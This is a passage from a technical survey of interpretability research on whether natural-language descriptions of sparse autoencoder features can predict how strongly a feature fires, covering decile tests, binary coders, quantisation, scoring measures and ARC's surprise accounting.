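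Paulo and Belrose also used examples to study strength. In their basic test, a reader sees five passages of 32 tokens. Four come from the same decile of a feature's activation range, and the feature does not fire on the other one. The reader has to pick out that one, so guessing would be right 20% of the time. Paulo and Belrose took the test themselves for 105 features of SAEs trained on SmolLM2, a language model with 135 million parameters. They were right 64% of the time, and 78% when the four passages came from the highest deciles. Their accuracy was above 80% for about a third of the features and below 30% for one in seven.

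Language models tended to do well on the same features as the researchers, and Claude 3.5 Sonnet's scores had a rank correlation of 0.83 with theirs. Llama 3.1 8B, which EleutherAI used for its strength predictions on Gemma 2 9B, did much worse. It picked out the passage that didn't belong with four real examples only 27% of the time, so the failure to predict strength is probably due in part to the model.

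In the test of strength, the feature fires in all five passages, but one comes from a different decile. Paulo and Belrose reasoned that if a feature is simply on or off and has a single meaning, the deciles should look alike and the reader should do no better than chance. If its value tracks the degree of something, distant deciles should be easy to tell apart, and it shouldn't matter whether the odd passage is weaker or stronger than the others.

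Llama 3.1 70B took this test on 3,700 features, and the results fit neither picture.

| Four passages from | Odd passage from | Accuracy (chance is 20%) |
|---|---|---|
| Highest decile | Lowest decile | 51% |
| Neighbouring deciles | Neighbouring deciles | Close to chance |
| Low deciles | High deciles | About 13% |

A weak passage among four strong ones is often recognisable, so the text carries some information about strength. But even in this easiest case, Llama was wrong about half of the time. If it guessed at random among the five passages whenever it didn't recognise the weak one, it recognised the weak one in only about 39% of cases (0.39 + 0.61 × 0.2 ≈ 0.51).

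The result is probably below chance because weak passages vary more than strong ones. Strong passages tend to be clear examples of one theme, so a weak one stands out among them. But a strong passage placed among weak ones may look like the most typical of the five, which would lead the reader to pick one of the others.

Paulo and Belrose conclude that most features can't be both binary and limited to one meaning, but they found no clear evidence of features that measure a degree in a regular way. A second test, which compared the passages using a small model that turns text into vectors, separated the most distant deciles with an AUC of at most 0.7, where guessing gives 0.5. *Interpretable Discovery from Unstructured Data* (2025), which uses SAE features to measure concepts in text, leaves activation strength out of its default method on the grounds that it is not yet well understood.

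These tests suggest a limit on descriptions written in the usual way. The model that writes them works from the same kind of short passages, so it can't describe the difference between a strong and a weak activation if the passages don't show it. The limit is provisional because a stronger model than Llama 3.1 70B might detect more, and passages longer than 32 tokens might contain the missing context. It also applies only to descriptions based on passages, since a writer with access to the encoder's weights, or to the other features active on the same token, would have information about the strength that the passages don't contain.

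## Does the exact strength matter?

Leaving strength out of a description would matter little if strength carried little information. Paulo and colleagues support their view that a description should work as a yes-or-no classifier by comparing feature values to zero-inflated data, such as daily rainfall in a desert, which is zero on most days. Statisticians often model such data as a spike at zero plus a separate distribution for the positive amounts. That is a good reason to test separately how well descriptions predict whether a feature fires and how strongly, but such a model still includes the amounts.

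### How much variance an on-off rule explains

The formula used for the bridge example, μ²/(μ² + σ²), is an approximation for rare features, and the full version also depends on how often the feature fires. Suppose a feature fires on a fraction p of tokens, with μ and σ again the average and standard deviation of its positive values. Its average over all tokens is pμ and its average square is p(μ² + σ²), so its variance is

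Var(a) = p(μ² + σ²) − p²μ² = p[(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

A perfect on-off rule, which predicts μ whenever the feature fires, makes no error on silent tokens, and its average squared error on active ones is σ², so its error over the whole corpus is pσ². The share of variance it explains is

1 − pσ²/Var(a) = (1 − p)μ² / [(1 − p)μ² + σ²]

For a feature that fires on one token in 1,000 with an average value of 4, the share is 94% if σ is 1 and 50% if σ is 4.

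| σ/μ | Fires on 1 token in 1,000 | Fires on half of all tokens |
|---|---|---|
| 0.25 | 94% | 89% |
| 0.5 | 80% | 67% |
| 1 | 50% | 33% |
| 2 | 20% | 11% |

The firing rate matters only for very frequent features. *Dense SAE Latents Are Features, Not Bugs* (2025) calls a feature "dense" if it fires on more than 10% of tokens. At 10%, the share for σ = μ falls only from 50% to 47%, so for nearly all features the claim depends on the ratio σ/μ.

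Nobody seems to have published this ratio for the features of a real SAE, although anyone with stored activation values could compute it. Researchers who generate artificial data have to assume one. *SynthSAEBench* gives its features averages between 4 and 5 and standard deviations of around 0.5, before some adjustments for related features. The ratio is then about 0.1, and an on-off rule explains about 99% of the variance. *A Unified Theory of Sparse Dictionary Learning in Mechanistic Interpretability* (2025) adds an exponentially distributed random amount to a fixed minimum. With a minimum of c and a random part averaging β, μ is c + β and σ is β. The on-off rule explains 50% of the variance if there is no minimum, and 80% if the minimum equals β.

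The long tails of real features look more like the exponential than a narrow bell curve. A JumpReLU threshold would act like the minimum, because it removes the smallest values. A share between 50% and 80% therefore seems more likely than 99%, but this is a guess from the general shape of the distributions.

Some features also have more than one typical strength. Gao and colleagues noticed that the values of features in their SAEs often cluster around several peaks, especially in early layers. *ContextBench* (2025) included a few two-peaked features in its test set because earlier work had described them as especially high-quality. If half of a rare feature's values are near 1 and half are near 9, an on-off rule explains 61% of the variance. A description that also distinguished the two groups of passages would explain nearly all of it, without giving an exact number for any passage.

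So far the on-off rule has been perfect, which real descriptions are not. For a rare feature, if the description's mistakes have nothing to do with strength and the predicted value is chosen to minimise the error, the share of variance explained is about

sensitivity × precision × μ²/(μ² + σ²)

where precision is the share of "active" predictions that are correct. With a sensitivity and a precision of 0.5 each, three quarters of the on-off rule's share is lost. If σ/μ is 0.25, the description explains about 24% of the variance. Correcting all its yes-or-no mistakes would add 70 percentage points, and predicting the strengths perfectly after that would add only 6. If σ equals μ, however, correcting the mistakes would add about 38 points and the strengths another 50. Paulo and colleagues are right about what to fix first, at least for features with a narrow range of values, but it doesn't follow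 that the remainder is small.

Variance is an imperfect measure of how much the exact strength matters, though, because later layers may be insensitive to large differences in strength but sensitive to small ones. A more direct test is to remove the differences and measure how much worse the network performs.

### Features that can only be on or off

In *Binary Sparse Coding for Interpretability*, Quirke, Shabalin and Belrose (2025) trained SAEs and transcoders whose features can only be 0 or 1, to address a common worry that ordinary SAEs hide uninterpretable information in the exact strength of each active feature. In one example, from a transcoder for SmolLM2-135M, a feature seems to fire inside documentation strings in Python code in the top seven deciles of its activation range. In the lower deciles, it fires in a wider range of contexts unrelated to code. If the decoder uses those weak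 activations, part of the reconstruction depends on something that a description of code symbols leaves out.

They made a small change to the usual design by adding a step that sets every positive value to 1 after TopK has picked the k largest features. This step has a slope of zero almost everywhere, which would leave the encoder with nothing to learn from. During training, they therefore used the slope of a smooth S-shaped curve instead. A transcoder's decoder directions can have any length, so a binary feature's contribution to the output can be large or small, but it must be the same every time the feature fires.

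Quirke and colleagues sampled 400 features from each transcoder, had Llama 3.1 describe them, and scored the descriptions with fuzzing and detection. On SmolLM2-135M, descriptions of the binary features scored as well as or better than those of the ordinary ones on fuzzing, in every layer and for every k. But the binary versions explained less of the variance in the model's activations, and putting them into the model raised its loss more.

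The better scores overstate how accurate the descriptions are. One binary feature had perfect scores with a description about the verb "search" and its variants. But when the researchers read the passages, they found several of these words on which the feature did not fire, including one in a list of book titles. As in other tests with random inactive passages, the scorer had seen too few near misses to expose the error.

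The binary transcoders also contained more features that fire extremely often. In layer 9, one fired on more than half of all tokens, while no feature in the ordinary transcoder fired on more than 10%. These frequent features tended to have low scores, and the researchers could find no meaning in the one they examined. A plain average hides this problem because it counts every feature equally. Suppose 1,000 features each fire on 0.1% of tokens and score 0.9, and one more fires on half of all tokens and scores 0.5. The plain average is still about 0.9, but weighting each score by how often the feature fires lowers it to 0.77. When Quirke and colleagues weighted their scores by firing frequency, the ordinary transcoders for SmolLM2-135M often did better than the binary ones.

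They suspect that the information in weak activations had moved into the frequent features. If so, making features binary moves the uninterpretable part without removing it. They conclude that they "cannot recommend binary sparse coders for most purposes", and suggest that some mixing of meanings may be impossible to remove from neural activations. They say they can't prove this, and their results for a larger model, SmolLM2-1.7B, point the other way.

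| F1 score on SmolLM2-1.7B | Binary | Ordinary |
|---|---|---|
| Fuzzing, plain average | 0.88 | 0.78 |
| Detection, plain average | 0.84 | 0.67 |
| Fuzzing, weighted by frequency | 0.80 | 0.66 |
| Detection, weighted by frequency | 0.70 | 0.67 |

On the larger model, the binary features stay ahead even after weighting. This result comes from a single training run, compared with three for each setting on the smaller model, so it is weak evidence that scale solves the problem. Still, it is a good reason not to generalize from the reversal on SmolLM2-135M.

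Removing strength does not seem to make very frequent features unavoidable. *Binary Autoencoder for Mechanistic Interpretability of Large Language Models* (Cho, Yang and colleagues, 2026) also restricted features to 0 and 1, but replaced TopK with a penalty on the entropy of the features over each batch of training examples. Entropy here measures how unpredictable the on-off states are, so the penalty is much larger for a feature that is on half of the time than for one that is nearly always off. On two Llama 3.2 models, the resulting features fired rarely, with none of the frequent ones that appeared in ordinary SAEs. In layer 11 of the smaller model, 3,882 features had descriptions that fitted at least some new examples, compared with 2,540 for a TopK SAE. The average score was lower, at 0.36 against 0.44, which Cho and colleagues attribute to complex features that are hard to put into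 words. These scores are hard to compare with the fuzzing and detection results because the scoring method is different.

Cho and colleagues still needed a strength to decide which features mattered most on a given token. They computed one from rarity, so a feature that is usually off counts more when it is on.

### Rounding to a few levels

Between an exact value and a simple "on" there are many intermediate degrees of precision. Ayonrinde, Pearce and Sharkey (2024), in *Interpretability as Compression*, treat an SAE as a way of sending a model's activation vector to someone who has the decoder. The sender has to state which features are active and how strong each one is. If L₀ features are active out of D, and each value takes B bits, the message needs at most about

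L₀ × (B + log₂ D) bits

In an SAE on GPT-2 with 25,000 features, 65 are active on an average token. Naming each active feature takes about 14.6 bits (log₂ D), and Ayonrinde and colleagues assume another 7 bits for its strength, which gives 1,405 bits per token. About 455 of these bits, or roughly a third, are for the strengths. This share shrinks as SAEs grow, because naming a feature takes more bits. With 34 million features and the same precision, it would be 22%.

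Seven bits allow 128 different strengths, which may be more than the decoder needs. When Ayonrinde and colleagues trained SAEs on MNIST, a set of handwritten digit images, they rounded the values to about 5 bits, or 32 levels. The average squared error changed by about 0.0001, compared with a target error of 0.0150. These SAEs worked on images instead of a language model's activations, so the number of levels may not apply to language models.

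Even 32 levels is far more than a sentence could convey, but most of the benefit may come from the first few. The table gives the share of variance that a perfect predictor would explain for a rare feature under two invented distributions. In one, the positive values are spread evenly between zero and a maximum, and in the other they follow an exponential curve. The cut-offs between levels minimise the error.

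| What the predictor distinguishes | Evenly spread values | Exponential values |
|---|---|---|
| Off or on | 75% | 50% |
| Off, weak or strong | 94% | 82% |
| Off or one of four strengths | 98% | 95% |

For the exponential curve, the best cutoff between "weak" and "strong" is about 1.6 times the average value, which makes one activation in five strong. A description that reliably separated strong activations from weak ones would recover almost two thirds of the variance that the on-off rule misses. The predictor would also need a typical value for each level.

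Cho and colleagues found a similar pattern when they combined several binary units into one feature with more levels. With one bit per feature, the reconstruction loss in layer 11 was 0.0110. It fell to 0.0077 with two bits, 0.0070 with three and 0.0066 with four. The second bit accounted for three quarters of the total improvement. The comparison stops at four bits and doesn't include exact values.

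Adding bits also reduced the number of active features, from 5,464 with one bit to 2,841 with four. Cho and colleagues think that a binary autoencoder splits a continuous property into several features, and that extra bits merge them again. If so, one feature for redness with a variable strength might become separate features for slight, moderate and intense red. Which features are on would then indicate the strength. That could help descriptions, because "intense red" is easier to put into words than a value of 7.3, but only if the describing model distinguished the three features.

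### Circuits whose units have two values

Reconstruction tests penalise the loss of any detail in a vector, even detail the model doesn't use. In *Weight-sparse transformers have interpretable circuits*, Gao, Rajaram and colleagues (2025) instead tested whether a model could still do a particular task when each of its units was limited to two values. They argue that to explain a feature fully, one must either explain why it fired as strongly as it did or claim that the strength doesn't matter. If it doesn't matter, replacing one "on" value with another should leave the model's behaviour unchanged.

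The OpenAI researchers trained small language models on Python code while forcing most of the weights to be zero. In the sparsest models, only about one weight in 1,000 was nonzero, so each unit had few connections. The researchers wrote 20 tasks in which the model must choose between two possible next tokens, such as a single or a double quotation mark to close a string. For each task, they searched for the smallest set of units (the circuit) that could reach a loss of 0.15 with all other units fixed at their average values. That loss corresponds to a typical probability of about 86% for the right token.

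They then allowed each unit in the circuit only two values, low and high, with the cut-off halfway between them. To choose the starting values, they tried splitting each unit's observed range at one quarter, one half and three quarters, took the average on each side of the split, and kept the version that harmed performance least. During training, they gradually changed each unit's response from a straight line into a sharp step. They then measured the loss on the task again.

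Many circuits still worked with two-valued units. The results were noisy, but among models with the same number of nonzero weights, larger ones tended to work better with such units. Among models of the same total size, those with more nonzero weights worked better, even though their circuits were larger and in that respect harder to understand. Perhaps a unit in a very small circuit has to represent several distinctions at once, while a larger circuit can use a separate unit for each.

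Other units needed more than two values. One unit in the circuit for counting brackets had three meaningful levels, for text outside a list, inside a list, and inside a nested list. The values of units that help attention find earlier tokens sometimes rose steadily through the text, which made the model attend more to recent tokens. Gao, Rajaram and colleagues still consider such units understandable. A short description could cover them if it stated what each level meant or what the value increased with.

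The successes are less surprising given that each task has only two possible answers, so a circuit can often pass on all it needs to in on-off signals. A task that involved estimating a quantity or weighing several pieces of evidence might be harder to reduce to such signals. The experiment also used neurons and other basic parts of small, specially trained models, and the researchers chose the two values by optimising performance. It therefore shows that some computations don't need graded strengths, but not how common this is among SAE features in ordinary language models.

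### Which uses need the number

Much work with features uses only whether a feature fires, not how strongly. A label such as "references to the Golden Gate Bridge" is useful for browsing whether the feature's value is 2 or 9. Strength also has no role in one of the tests that Paulo and colleagues developed, which treats a description as a search query. A small model turns the description and a set of passages into vectors, and the description does well if its vector is closer to those of the passages that activate the feature than to those of the others. Someone who wanted the clearest examples first would need at least a ranking by strength.

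Classification can often work without feature strengths too. Quirke and colleagues trained small classifiers to detect particular concepts from a few transcoder features on SmolLM2-135M. After they fine-tuned the transcoders, the binary versions scored higher than the ordinary ones in three of four layers (67.8 to 60.4 in layer 9, for example) but lower in the first layer (64.0 to 69.1).

Statistics about which features fire together also need only on-off data. *Pre-Intervention Prediction of Sparse Autoencoder Steering Side Effects* (2026) calculates how often each feature fires in the contexts where a given feature fires, counting any value above a small cut-off as firing. But a cut-off can make strength matter again. *Measuring Monosemanticity in Sparse Autoencoders via Latent Activation Coherence* (2026) also converts values to on or off before scoring features, but bases its cut-off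 on the mean. To reproduce such a score from descriptions, a predictor would have to know which activations are strong enough to count.

Reconstruction clearly needs a number for how strongly a feature fires, as the failed attempt in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language* suggests. How precise that number must be depends on how much the feature contributes to the reconstruction. Gao and colleagues' 2024 SAE paper defines a feature's importance as its average squared activation, p(μ² + σ²), which approximates the extra reconstruction error from removing it. The paper found that some features are far more important than the typical one. Supplying accurate strengths for these features alone might therefore remove much of the error, if their strengths vary enough.

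Strength matters differently for monitoring. A monitor that raises an alarm when a feature exceeds a threshold can read the true value from the encoder, so it doesn't need a prediction. But the person who sets the threshold has to know what kinds of text exceed it. In the bridge example, a threshold of 4 would catch the drivers and the painters but miss the mug, although the description fits all three. Templeton and colleagues examined examples at different strengths and found that the real feature responds weakly to other bridges and monuments, which is the kind of information that helps in choosing a threshold.

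Predicting what the model will do can require knowing exactly how strongly a feature fires, even when the output is a simple choice. In OpenAI's bracket-counting circuit, the choice between one closing bracket and two depends on whether the value for nesting depth passes a threshold inside the model. Someone who knows only that the unit is active can't tell whether the model will produce one bracket or two.

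## What would an explanation have to state to yield a number?

A few units of neural networks already have explanations that yield a number. *AlgZoo*, from the Alignment Research Center (ARC), contains very small networks trained on simple tasks. One has 432 parameters, reads ten numbers in turn and outputs the position of the second largest. ARC worked out from the weights that one of its 16 neurons holds approximately the amount by which the latest number exceeds the largest earlier one (or exceeds zero, if all the earlier ones were negative). After 0.3, 1.2 and 2.0, its value is about 0.8. A typical label, such as "fires on a new maximum", would correctly describe when the neuron fires but not how strongly.

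*Evaluating Neuron Explanations* (Oikarinen, Yan and Weng, 2025) sets the same goal for explanations in general, which is to approximate the function from an input to a unit's activation in a form humans can interpret. A topic such as "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" describes only part of such a function.

### The missing parts

The function needs inputs that someone can measure in the text. An SAE's encoder computes the exact value, using 768 weights and a constant for GPT-2 small, but its input is the model's activation vector, which a reader of the text doesn't have. "Mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" is closer to measurable, but it doesn't specify whether "the bridge" counts two sentences later or which token of a mention the value applies to.

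A rule then has to turn these inputs into one value. It can be a sum, a maximum or a table with a few rows, as long as two people who apply it to the same passage get the same result. The rule also needs a threshold, because a feature is zero on nearly every token. Without a threshold, slight traces of a concept would produce false positives, which caused most of the drop in model performance in *Partially Rewriting a Transformer in Natural Language*.

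Context can raise or lower the value, so the rule also needs terms for context. Measuring each term separately and adding up the results is risky. If two cues nearly always occur together and jointly raise the value by 2, comparing passages with and without each cue gives 2 for each, and the sum predicts 4. Selbæk and Hammer (2026), in *Evaluating Explanation Methods by the Predictors They Induce*, prove a related result for models of tabular data. Adding up a model's average response to each input gives the best additive summary when the inputs are independent, but this guarantee fails when they are not, and words in a text are strongly dependent on each other.

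The scale of a feature's activations is a convention, so the explanation has to state which scale it uses. It also needs an error range, since a simple rule will rarely give the exact value. ARC's account of the 432-parameter network gives approximate formulas for single neurons but no error range, and ARC lists the unaddressed approximation error as one reason it doesn't yet understand the network.

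The last part is the set of texts the rule covers. A rule fitted to English prose may fail on Python code. Even a rule that works on both will have a different average error on each, so its overall error depends on the mix. ARC similarly points out that predicting a model's behaviour requires measuring how often people ask for homework help rather than relationship advice, because no analysis of the network can reveal it.

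### The bridge description rewritten

The table turns "mentions of the Golden Gate Bridge" into a statement with all of these parts. The numbers are invented. Each input is 1 if its condition holds and 0 if it doesn't.

| Part | Statement for the bridge feature |
|---|---|
| Inputs | *name*: the token completes "Golden Gate Bridge"; *other*: it completes the name of another bridge; *crossing*: someone is crossing the named bridge; *picture*: the sentence is about a picture of it |
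| Rule, with context terms | z = 7 × name + 2.5 × other + 4 × crossing − 4 × picture − 2 |
| Threshold | The value is z if z is above 0.8, and 0 otherwise |
| Scale | The decoder direction has length 1, and the model's vectors are unscaled |
| Error range | Within 1.5 of the true value in 90% of active cases |
| Coverage | All tokens of English prose |

For the drivers in the earlier example, z is 7 + 4 − 2 = 9. For the painters it is 7 − 2 = 5, and for the mug it is 7 − 4 − 2 = 1. All three match the true values. The statement also yields predictions that the label doesn't. A driver on the Brooklyn Bridge should produce a value of 4.5. A painter on the same bridge gives a z of only 0.5, which the threshold turns into 0.

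But the perfect fit to the three passages is no evidence for the rule, because three adjustable numbers can reproduce any three values. The painters passage determines the 5, the drivers passage the +4 and the mug passage the −4. If the mug passage had come out at 3, changing −4 to −2 would have made the rule fit again. The rule therefore isn't "hard to vary", a term that *Evaluating Explanations* (Ayonrinde and Jaburi, 2025) borrows from the physicist David Deutsch for good explanations, which can't easily be adjusted to fit a result that contradicts them. The paper also distinguishes accuracy on data available when the explanation was written from success on later data, and only later data can test the bridge rule.

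### Scoring the number

Selbæk and Hammer's method of testing explanations suits such a statement. They turn each explanation into a predictor, fit only its overall level, and measure how well it reproduces the model's outputs on unseen data. They avoid a more flexible fit because it could learn things that the explanation doesn't contain, and the explanation would then get credit for them. Quantile normalisation had a similar effect in the Pythia-160M experiment because it took the numbers from the feature's own distribution. If a statement includes its scale, even the overall level shouldn't need fitting.

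The score should include the absolute error, because a correlation ignores scale. It should also compare the predictions with a very simple rival, which always predicts the feature's average value when active. Write aᵢ for the true values of the active cases, pᵢ for the predictions and μ for that average. The gain over the rival is

G = 1 − Σ(aᵢ − pᵢ)² / Σ(aᵢ − μ)²

The score is 1 for perfect predictions, 0 for predictions no better than always guessing the average, and negative for worse ones. The table gives the score for the three bridge passages.

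| Predictions (true values 9, 5 and 1) | Correlation | Average absolute error | G |
|---|---|---|---|
| 8, 6 and 2 | 0.98 | 1.0 | 0.91 |
| 6, 5 and 4 | 1.00 | 2.0 | 0.44 |
| 5, 5 and 5 | undefined | 2.7 | 0 |
| 90, 50 and 10 | 1.00 | 45 | −270 |

Predictions can correlate positively with the true values and still do worse than always guessing the average. If the predictions have the right average and the right spread, and their correlation with the true values is ρ, their average squared error is 2(1 − ρ) times the variance. G is then 2ρ − 1, so the predictions beat the average only if ρ is above 0.5. At 0.21, the best correlation that EleutherAI measured among active features, G would be −0.58. Multiplying each prediction's distance from the average by ρ raises G to ρ², or about 0.04. Someone with such a weak predictor should therefore keep predictions close to the average and give a wide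 error range.

G covers only active cases, because if silent ones were included, a predictor could get most of its score by predicting zeros. The statement therefore needs a separate test of whether it identifies the active cases, and the choice of measure matters there too. Oikarinen and colleagues give the example of a neuron that fires on pets, tested on pictures of two dogs, a cat, a bear, a monkey and a flamingo. Recall, the share of active cases that the description covers, is perfect for "animal" as well as "pet", and precision, the share of covered cases that are active, is perfect for "dog".

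They turned this into two checks on 18 measures. One check deletes half of the correct labels at random, which makes the description too narrow, and the other makes it too broad. The score on a sound measure should fall both times. Only five measures passed both checks: correlation, cosine similarity, F1, intersection over union and the area under the precision-recall curve. Correlation failed when they calculated it on a mixture of top and random examples, the design that Bills and colleagues had used. Oikarinen and colleagues stress that passing is a minimum requirement. Ordinary correlation would fail a further check that doubled every prediction, because doubling doesn't change it.

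Some tests check only whether a predictor can put the values in order. In *From Activation to Intervention* (2026), which explains features of image models, GPT-5.6-Terra uses an explanation to predict which of two images activates the feature more. Each test set has five image pairs for each of 1,000 features. This is a sensible intermediate step, because a predictor that can't order two images can't predict their values either.

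The error range needs its own score, because a range of 0 to 10 would cover all three bridge passages and rule out almost nothing. Ayonrinde and Jaburi distinguish accuracy, which is the probability an explanation assigns to what actually happened, from precision, which is how narrowly it concentrates its predictions. A 90% range should contain about 90% of the true values, and if two ranges both do, the narrower one is better.

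### Accuracy against length

A table listing every possible input with its value would get a perfect result on all of these scores, but nobody would learn anything from it. It would also be impossible to write down, because a vocabulary of 50,000 tokens allows about 10¹⁵⁰ passages of 32 tokens. A table of the passages in one corpus is possible, but it has no entry for a new passage. Shortness alone doesn't make an explanation good either. In Selbæk and Hammer's experiments, two common measures that reward simple explanations gave better scores to deliberately damaged explanations than to intact ones.

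ARC proposes measuring accuracy and length in the same unit, in *Formal verification, heuristic explanations and surprise accounting*. The unit is the bit, and the formula is

total surprise = surprise of the explanation + surprise given the explanation

The surprise of the explanation measures how many things it has to state that could have been otherwise. The surprise given the explanation measures how unlikely the observed behaviour remains to someone who knows the explanation. ARC's example is a circuit of AND, OR and NOT gates that has eight inputs and outputs TRUE for all 256 input combinations. Without an explanation, each output is as surprising as a coin toss, which is one bit, so the total surprise is 256 bits.

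| What the explanation points out | Its own surprise | Remaining surprise | Total |
|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing | 0 | 256 | 256 |
| The last gate is an OR | 1 | 106.25 | 107.25 |
| Also how the NOT gates in the two halves correspond | 16 | 91.17 | 107.17 |
| Also that each AND in one half matches an OR in the other | 23 | 0 | 23 |

An OR gate with random inputs outputs TRUE three quarters of the time, so each of the 256 outputs now carries log₂(1/0.75), or 0.415 bits. Describing the pattern of NOT gates takes 15 more bits and saves barely more than that. This description is worthwhile only in combination with the last observation, that one half of the circuit always outputs the opposite of the other. One of the two halves must then be TRUE, so the OR gate always outputs TRUE and nothing remains to explain.

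By this standard, a lookup table is sometimes the right explanation. If a network has memorised some facts and no explanation with a lower total accounts for its behaviour, ARC considers the table good enough. A feature that fires on a few particular tokens could be explained this way, with a table that gives one typical value for each token.

ARC's examples concern the output of a whole circuit or network, but similar accounting can determine how many terms the bridge rule should have. ARC notes that the total closely resembles the Bayesian information criterion, a statistical formula in which each extra coefficient adds about ½ log₂ n bits for n observations. If the errors follow a bell curve, a term that removes a share f of the remaining error variance saves (n/2) × log₂(1/(1 − f)) bits. Suppose that defining "someone is crossing the named bridge" takes 100 bits. With 1,000 active cases,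 the coefficient adds 5 bits, and the term must remove about 14% of the remaining variance to be worth including. With 100,000 cases, 0.15% is enough, so a common feature justifies a longer explanation than a rare one.

A short explanation can also pass a test simply by containing the answer. ARC encountered this problem when it tried to define a good explanation as one that lets an algorithm estimate a network's average output at least as accurately as random sampling does in the same computing time. An explanation consisting only of that average would qualify. ARC's *Competing with sampling* prevents this by requiring good estimates for randomly chosen questions about the network, from an explanation roughly no longer than the network's parameters. For a feature, testing the explanation on passages chosen after it is final serves the same purpose.

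### Proofs as explanations

Gross, Agrawal and colleagues (2024), in *Compact Proofs of Model Performance via Mechanistic Interpretability*, weighed the same two things using formal proofs. They trained 151 small transformers to output the largest of four whole numbers from 0 to 63. The networks do this by paying more attention to larger numbers, by a factor of about 3.4 for each increase of one, and copying the number that gets the most attention. The researchers used this account to prove a lower bound on a network's accuracy. They measured a proof's length by the number of arithmetic operations needed to check it.

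| Proof | Operations | Accuracy it guarantees, on average |
|---|---|---|
| Run the network on all 16.8 million inputs | 2⁴⁷ (about 140 trillion) | 0.9992 |
| Treat the network's parts separately and check inputs with at most three different numbers | 2²⁵ (about 34 million) | 0.953 |
| Use the whole account of the mechanism | 2²¹ (about 2 million) | 0.70 |

The first proof is the lookup table again, exact and uninformative. The second is about four million times shorter and loses less than five percentage points. The third is only 16 times shorter than the second and loses 25 points. Most of that loss comes from small leftovers that the account doesn't explain. A proof has to allow for the worst possible combination of them, which in one case made the bound on the error orders of magnitude larger than the error itself.

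Ayonrinde and Jaburi rate compact proofs as a promising method because they account for so many qualities of a good explanation. ARC, which supported the work, thinks proofs will never be practical for large networks. It prefers to assume that whatever an explanation leaves out has no hidden pattern until someone points one out, and to estimate its effect instead of bounding it. For the same small transformer, ARC's estimates came much closer to the true accuracy than the proofs did, although an estimate, unlike a proof, can be wrong. For predicting how strongly a feature fires, an estimate with an error range is probably enough. A guaranteed bound that had to allow for every possible context would often be too wide to use.

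ARC's results also show how quickly full explanations become hard to find as networks grow. For a network with 10 parameters and an error rate of about 1 in 13,000, ARC found an explanation with a total surprise of about 40 bits, which it counts as full understanding. It more or less understands a network with 32 parameters. It still can't explain the 432-parameter network, even though it has good formulas for several of the neurons, so explaining single units well is evidently not enough to explain the whole network.

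### Whether words can do the job

The interpretability researcher Lee Sharkey separates two kinds of description and thinks that understanding requires both. A mathematical description breaks the network into parts, such as features with their encoder weights, and a semantic description explains what those parts mean. Either kind can be accurate or inaccurate, short or long, and a good description of one kind doesn't guarantee a good one of the other. The encoder's formula is exact, but nobody could tell from its 768 weights that the feature relates to a bridge. The label is short and meaningful but doesn't specify how strongly the feature fires.

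Huang and colleagues doubt that ordinary language is the right medium for explanations. For example, the neuron description "sentence-ending punctuation, specifically periods" could include or exclude the question mark. More than 30% of the descriptions that OpenAI published for GPT-2 XL contain the phrase "related to", and "pizza and related food items" might cover pizza toppings, all Italian food or both. People settle such questions in conversation by asking, which a reader of a stored description can't do. Huang and colleagues consider a restricted form of English with fixed meanings, but point out that readers would need training to use it, so an existing formal language, such as a programming language, may be better.

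A formal statement works well for some inputs. A few lines of code can check unambiguously whether a token is a full stop, but no short program can check whether someone is crossing a bridge. A program for that would have to ask a language model a question in English, so the formal statement would still depend on vague wording.

ARC goes further and doesn't require that people be able to understand the explanation. It expects explanations in a formal language, which may be as large and incomprehensible as the network itself. An algorithm would use them to estimate quantities such as the chance of a catastrophic output. This suits ARC's purpose because an estimate can be useful even if nobody understands where it came from, but feature descriptions have to be understandable because they are meant to let people understand and check what a model is doing.

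Words also help people make predictions about cases no one has measured. Anyone who knows that a feature concerns the Golden Gate Bridge can guess that it might fire on the bridge's Spanish name, and can then test the guess. The rule in the table covers only English prose, so it gives no value for the Spanish name. A score for numerical predictions reflects this benefit only if the test includes such cases. Selbæk and Hammer accept a similar limit on their method. It measures how much information a fixed formula can extract from an explanation, and they leave the question of what a person can understand to experiments with people.

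Words and mathematics are easier to combine than these positions suggest. The rewritten bridge statement uses words for its inputs and numbers for everything else. For ARC's neuron, words can also express the rule: "the amount by which the latest number exceeds the largest earlier one" is plain English and gives 0.8. This is possible because the relationship between the neuron's input and its value is simple. It is still unknown whether typical SAE features have such a relationship, with a short list of nameable inputs that accounts for most of the variation in strength.

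## Can text be improved or trained until it carries the numbers?

Most of the descriptions tested so far come from language models that weren't trained to write them, and most of the simulators weren't trained to use them. Training could improve both models, and a stricter test or a format that includes numbers could improve the descriptions. A more radical approach is to train a model to describe a whole activation vector instead of one feature at a time.

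### Revising a description against near misses

Random passages rarely show that a description such as "the word stop" is too broad, so a stricter test uses text that fits the description but doesn't activate the feature. Bills and colleagues had GPT-4 think of possible counterexamples to a neuron's description, measured the neuron's activations on them, and had GPT-4 revise the description using the results. This raised the simulation scores.

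*Revising and Falsifying Sparse Autoencoder Feature Explanations* (Ma, Pfrommer and Sojoudi, 2025) does something similar for SAE features. It uses a similarity measure to find near misses, which are sentences that resemble those that activate the feature but don't activate it. For a feature that fires on "stop" after "don't", a near miss might be a sentence about a bus stop. The method also splits each description into separate components, because a single sentence tends to be too broad and to ignore a feature's other meanings. A program then revises the description step by step, exploring alternatives as branches of a tree. *NeuronScope* (2026) likewise attributes vague neuron descriptions to forcing a single description on each neuron.

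Ma and colleagues report that the new format and the tree search both improved the descriptions, and that near misses exposed biases in earlier methods. Near misses test when a feature fires, not how strongly, because its true value on each of them is zero. They can show that a description is too broad, but not whether it ranks "don't stop" and "won't stop" in the right order. A description with components could include a typical strength for each one, but checking those numbers would require passages on which the feature fires at different strengths.

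### Training the writer and the reader

In *Scaling Automatic Neuron Description*, Choi, Huang and colleagues (2024) at the research organisation Transluce trained both a model that writes descriptions of neurons in Llama 3.1 8B and the simulator that uses them. For each neuron in a training sample, GPT-4o-mini wrote 50 descriptions and a simulator scored them on new passages. The researchers then fine-tuned GPT-4o-mini to write descriptions like the highest-scoring ones. Descriptions of the same neuron can differ greatly in quality. In one example, five descriptions scored between 0.01 and 0.86, and the best simply listed word fragments such as "ab", "stab" and "LAB".

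They fine-tuned Llama 3.1 8B as the simulator, training it to predict a whole number from 0 to 10 for every token of a passage. They also had a human expert describe 100 neurons. The expert wrote about three descriptions per neuron, and could check each draft against the trained simulator and revise it. The table gives the average simulation scores on new passages.

| Simulator | Expert's descriptions | Trained writer's descriptions |
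|---|---|---|
| Llama 3.1 70B, not trained for the task | 0.34 | 0.38 |
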